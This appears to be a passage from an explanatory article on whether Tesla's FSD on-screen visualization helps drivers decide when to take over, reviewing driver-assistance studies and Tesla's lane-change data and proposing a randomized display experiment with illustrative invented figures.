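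According to NOLN's *IIHS Report*, almost all participants understood when the car had detected a vehicle ahead or adjusted its speed. When a vehicle ahead was still beyond the system's detection range, the display accurately showed that the system had detected nothing, but most participants struggled to work out what that meant, whether or not they had received the training.

This test measured understanding, so it cannot show whether anyone would have braked. It does suggest that a missing vehicle is harder to interpret than a drawn one, even for people who aren't driving. An empty screen also looks the same whether a vehicle is too far away to detect or the system has failed to detect one it should have. In the first case the icon will normally appear as the gap closes, but in the second the driver may have to intervene.

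### What happens to takeovers

A few older experiments did measure takeovers, including two that Colley and colleagues describe, in which drivers saw a display of the automation's uncertainty. Beller and colleagues showed drivers a simple human-like symbol whenever the system reached its limits. Drivers who saw it had more time left before a collision when they took over, and they trusted the automation more. Helldin and colleagues used bars to show how certain the automation was. Their drivers also took over faster, but trusted the automation less.

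The two displays had similar effects on takeovers but opposite effects on trust. The experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason not to predict takeovers from trust ratings. A researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that one display made drivers more dependent on the car and the other made them more careful.

Drivers can also prefer information that helps them less. Kaufman and colleagues cite a simulator study by Koo and colleagues in which drivers received messages about what the car was doing, why, or both. Drivers preferred to hear only the reason, but drove most safely with both. If Tesla chose a display by asking owners which they liked, it might reject the one that would help them most.

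Even these results don't transfer easily to a Tesla. The symbol and the bars showed drivers directly that the system was uncertain, while Tesla drivers have to guess this from a flickering or missing icon. Kunze and colleagues, whose work Colley and colleagues summarise, argued that reading uncertainty from the instrument cluster adds to a driver's workload. They used a strip of light and a vibrating seat instead, which let drivers keep more of their attention on the road.

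### Takeovers on real roads

Field data avoid the artificial setting of a video, but they rarely record what the driver was looking at. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collects 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in cars of 23 makes. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and after the driver assistance switched off. The clips include video of the road and data on the car's motion, the driver's pedal and steering inputs, and the state of the assistance, but they don't show the driver's eyes or what the dashboard displayed.

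The researchers reviewed the clips by hand and kept 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. In 65.6 per cent of those with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the assistance switched off. A log that records only when the assistance switched off would therefore make many drivers look slower to react than they were.

The danger also doesn't end when the driver takes over. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing in on the one ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell in the next five seconds below its lowest point in the previous five. In cases with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

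Wang and Zhou also found that takeovers were more likely when the assistance let the car ahead loom more than a human driver would, according to their model of how people brake. Looming is how quickly the gap is closing relative to its size, calculated as the closing speed divided by the gap. At a closing speed of 4 metres per second, the looming value is 0.2 per second when the gap is 20 metres and 0.4 per second when it is 10 metres.

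Drivers can see looming through the windscreen, so this result offers a simple explanation for many takeovers that doesn't involve a display. But it is an association across many cars, and some drivers may also have checked a screen.

Eye-movement data can show that a driver looked at the screen, but not whether the driver would have acted differently if the screen had been blank. The MIT-AVT project recorded 122 people over 511,000 miles (about 822,000 km) in production cars, and researchers have used its recordings to study drivers' gaze around the times they use Autopilot and similar systems. One study by Morando and colleagues (2021), cited by Nordhoff and De Winter, covers visual attention and steering-wheel control from when drivers turn Autopilot on until it is off again.

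Surveys and interviews have a different limitation because they rely on what drivers report. In a survey for a University of Waterloo thesis, Dikmen found that Tesla drivers trusted the car's automated driving highly and trusted it more as they gained experience. In the interviews that Suryana and colleagues analysed, one driver felt "very safe" mainly because of a habit of keeping a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. A questionnaire could record that driver as trusting the system, even though the driver felt safe largely because of being ready to override it.

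### Tesla's 513 million lane changes

The largest body of data on Tesla drivers comes from Tesla. *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence that the company published to support its request for European approval of FSD, covers 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America between 6 October and 5 December 2025. In the seven seconds before the lane change, the driver received a warning from the monitoring system in 2.5 per cent of cases and a request to look at the road in 0.6 per cent.

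Tesla takes these figures as evidence that drivers are highly attentive. The figures do suggest that long lapses of attention before a lane change are uncommon. Still, 2.5 per cent is about 13 million lane changes in two months, roughly 3 million of which followed a request to look at the road. The dashboard has no matching figure for lane changes that drivers make themselves, so it is hard to tell whether the rate is high or low for a supervising driver.

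Warnings also catch only some kinds of inattention. A driver who faces the road while thinking about something else, or who looks at the drawing for one second and then at the road for two, may not trigger one. If Tesla removed the drawing and every driver spent that time watching traffic instead, the number of warnings might barely change.

Tesla offers more detailed evidence from 28,307 lane changes in its engineering cars in Europe. It used a cabin camera to estimate where the driver was looking every tenth of a second for the five seconds before the car crossed the line. It then measured the share of lane changes in which the driver made at least one "relevant safety check", meaning a look at a side mirror, side window, the rear-view mirror or the screen.

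| Direction | Driving by hand | With FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| Right | 81.4% | 91.8% |

Counting glances at the screen makes these results hard to interpret. A driver who looked only at the drawing before every lane change would score 100 per cent, although Tesla's manual warns against using it to check the blind spot. Glances at the screen might explain part of the large difference on the right, because the central screen is to the driver's right in a left-hand-drive car. Tesla's separate charts for each direction of gaze could help to test this. But the screen also shows the map and the speed, so a driver who glances at it may not be looking at the drawing.

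The people in these cars were Tesla's European engineering drivers. Tesla trains them to use FSD with as little human input as possible, so their takeovers would be a poor guide to those of typical owners. Tesla reports that demonstration drives with people who were not trained safety drivers gave consistent results.

According to the dashboard, cars using FSD in North America also had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not adjust for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and that it shows an association, not a cause. Drivers may, for example, turn FSD off on the roads where a crash is most likely.

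Even a perfect comparison of crash rates would reveal little about whether the display prevents or causes crashes. Suppose FSD makes 1,000 mistakes that would each cause a crash unless the driver stepped in, and drivers with the display catch 990 of them, leaving 10 crashes. If drivers would have caught 985 without the display, it has prevented five crashes, but if they would have caught 995, it has caused five. Every car in Tesla's records had a display, so the records show only the 10 crashes and not how many would have happened without it.

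### A study that could settle the question

The missing comparison requires randomly assigning different displays to drivers of the same car. If drivers chose their own display, those who picked the full one might also be the most enthusiastic or the most careful, and researchers could not separate the display's effect from the effect of those traits.

One group would see the full visualization, including the planned path and highlighted objects. A second would see a reduced version with lanes and plain icons, and a third would see no visualization. All three would keep the speed readout and every warning, so the study would measure only the effect of the visualization. A difference between the first two groups would show the value of the planned path and highlighting, which seem, from previous experience with the display, to be its most useful parts.

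Each driver would then supervise a simulated car through a long drive with a few staged hazards, such as a man stepping out from between two vans. The researchers would decide in advance whether the car would brake for him and, separately, whether the display would draw him. Of the four possible combinations, two matter most for testing owners' rules. The display would show the man but the car would not brake for him, or the car would brake for him even though the display did not show him.

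In a simulator, researchers also know what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over, because they scripted it. The simulated car should not ask the driver to take over, because many real failures come without a request. Wang and Zhou point out that much of the laboratory research on takeovers has instead measured how quickly people respond to such requests.

When a driver takes over matters as much as whether they do. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h and the car does not respond, a driver who brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 7.7 metres to stop, so they must start braking within about 1.5 seconds. A driver who starts after 1.8 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h, yet a log of takeovers would include both drivers.

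Eye tracking would show whether drivers looked at the screen before acting. The main comparison should still be between the randomly assigned groups, whether or not their members looked, because comparing drivers who looked with those who didn't would bring back self-selection.

*Exploration of increasing driver's trust in a semi-autonomous vehicle through real-time visualizations* (Koegel, Furet and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned simulator test in Tokyo that would compare no display with two displays of the car's "effort". The test would track drivers' eyes, measure their grip on the wheel and score how well they handle each scene, but the paper gives no results. NHTSA has tested 96 people in real cars with Level 2 systems after giving them training that either matched or contradicted what the systems could do, which shows that researchers can control drivers' expectations as well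 as the equipment.

### Scoring the drivers

A simple score for each group is the percentage of hazards the car would fail to handle where drivers take over in time, minus the percentage of hazards it would handle where they take over anyway. Drivers who always take over and drivers who never do both score 0 (100 − 100 and 0 − 0), so only those who distinguish between the two situations score well. All the figures in the next table are invented.

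| Group | Takes over when the car would fail | Takes over when it would cope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 70% | 20% | 50 |
| Display that only raises trust | 55% | 5% | 50 |
| Display that helps drivers judge | 80% | 15% | 65 |

Drivers would rate the second display well in a questionnaire and find the trip more relaxing. They would also miss 45 per cent of the car's failures instead of 30 per cent, and their judgement would be no better. The score gives equal weight to missed failures and unnecessary takeovers, although they are not equally bad, so researchers would need to report both percentages beside it.

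The four combinations add a complication. Suppose drivers with the full display take over as follows:

| | Object not drawn | Object drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Car would fail | 90% | 60% |
| Car would cope | 50% | 10% |

These drivers respond to the drawing, since they take over far more often when an object is missing. Whether this helps depends on how often missing objects and failures occur together. If the experiment draws half of the objects in each row, the drivers take over at 75 per cent of failures and 30 per cent of the other hazards. Their score is 45, below the 50 for no display, because missing objects are unrelated to failures in this experiment.

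On the road, the display's omissions may be connected to the car's failures. The earlier worked example assumed that the display omits 50 per cent of the objects that the car fails with and 1 per cent of those it handles. The same drivers would then take over at 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 per cent of failures, and at 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.4 per cent of other hazards. Their score, the difference between the two, would be 64.6, much better than with no display.

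If the display omitted only 2 per cent of the objects that the car fails to handle, drivers would take over at 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 60 = 60.6 per cent of failures. The score would be 50.2, almost the same as with no display, but drivers would miss about 39 failures in 100 instead of 30. The icons would have reassured them, even though icons usually appeared just before failures too.

The experiment can therefore measure how people respond to the drawing, but researchers would need Tesla's records to find out how often the drawing is right about the car. They would need both measurements to calculate the display's effect. Drivers may also change their habits as they learn how reliable a display is, so percentages measured with one mix of correct and incorrect drawings might not hold exactly for another.

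The study would have to be much larger than most of those above. Detecting a difference between scores of 50 and 60 by the usual statistical standards (an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm) would take roughly 540 responses per group to each kind of hazard. If each driver faced four hazards that the car would handle and four that it would not, the three groups would need about 400 people in total. The real number would be higher because a cautious driver tends to be cautious every time, so eight responses from one person provide less information than one response from each of eight people.

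### Safety, novelty and software updates

Researchers cannot ethically stage failures with real pedestrians on public roads. A simulator is safe, but participants know nobody can get hurt and may wait longer before braking. A test track with soft dummies is more realistic, especially if the car has a second set of controls for a professional driver. In some track studies, a hidden human driver imitates an automated car, so researchers can choose exactly when it fails. Wang and Zhou say these studies have so far been small.

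Tesla could run a different part of the study on public roads, without staged events. It could send the same driving software to two random groups of owners, show one group the full visualization and the other a reduced version, and compare takeovers, glances and near misses. Tesla would have to keep every existing warning for both groups, tell owners about the trial, and stop it if one group began to have more dangerous incidents. To estimate whether the car would have failed, engineers could replay the recorded camera data through the driving software, though a replay can't show exactly how other road users would have reacted.

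Staged failures also change how drivers behave. Half of the hazards in this study would end in failure, compared with 1 object in 10,000 for the real car in the earlier example. After the first failure, a driver will probably watch the road much more closely than any commuter does. Each driver's first failure would give the cleanest evidence, but using only those would leave about 135 responses per group, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more in takeover rates.

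Novelty also complicates studies of the screen. A driver may stare at Reality View at first and ignore it a month later, or may need that month to learn what its errors look like. A single session would miss either change. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) improves on the usual design by following 74 people over three days, but Tesla owners use their displays for years. Ideally, the study would recruit people who have had the display for several months and train them on the reduced version until it no longer feels strange.

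Expectations that participants form outside the car matter too. Dikmen found that most Tesla drivers check several sources of information after a software update, so participants might already have seen videos of the failures the researchers had planned. A product's name may also influence people. NOLN reports that in another IIHS study, 6 per cent of people thought napping would be acceptable while using a system called Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for other systems. All three groups would therefore need the same instructions and the same name for the car's software.

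Software updates are the hardest obstacle to remove. A study of this size could take a year or more, and in that time Tesla might change the driving, the visualization or both, as it did with v15. If an update changed both, comparing owners before and after it would not separate the effects of the two changes. The researchers would have to use one version of the driving software throughout the study, and few owners might still be using that version when the results were published.

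Researchers could reduce the work by reusing the staged hazards in a smaller test after each major change to the display. If drivers still responded as before to objects the display shows and objects it omits, researchers would mainly need to update how often the car fails with each kind. Tesla could calculate that from recorded drives without recruiting new drivers.
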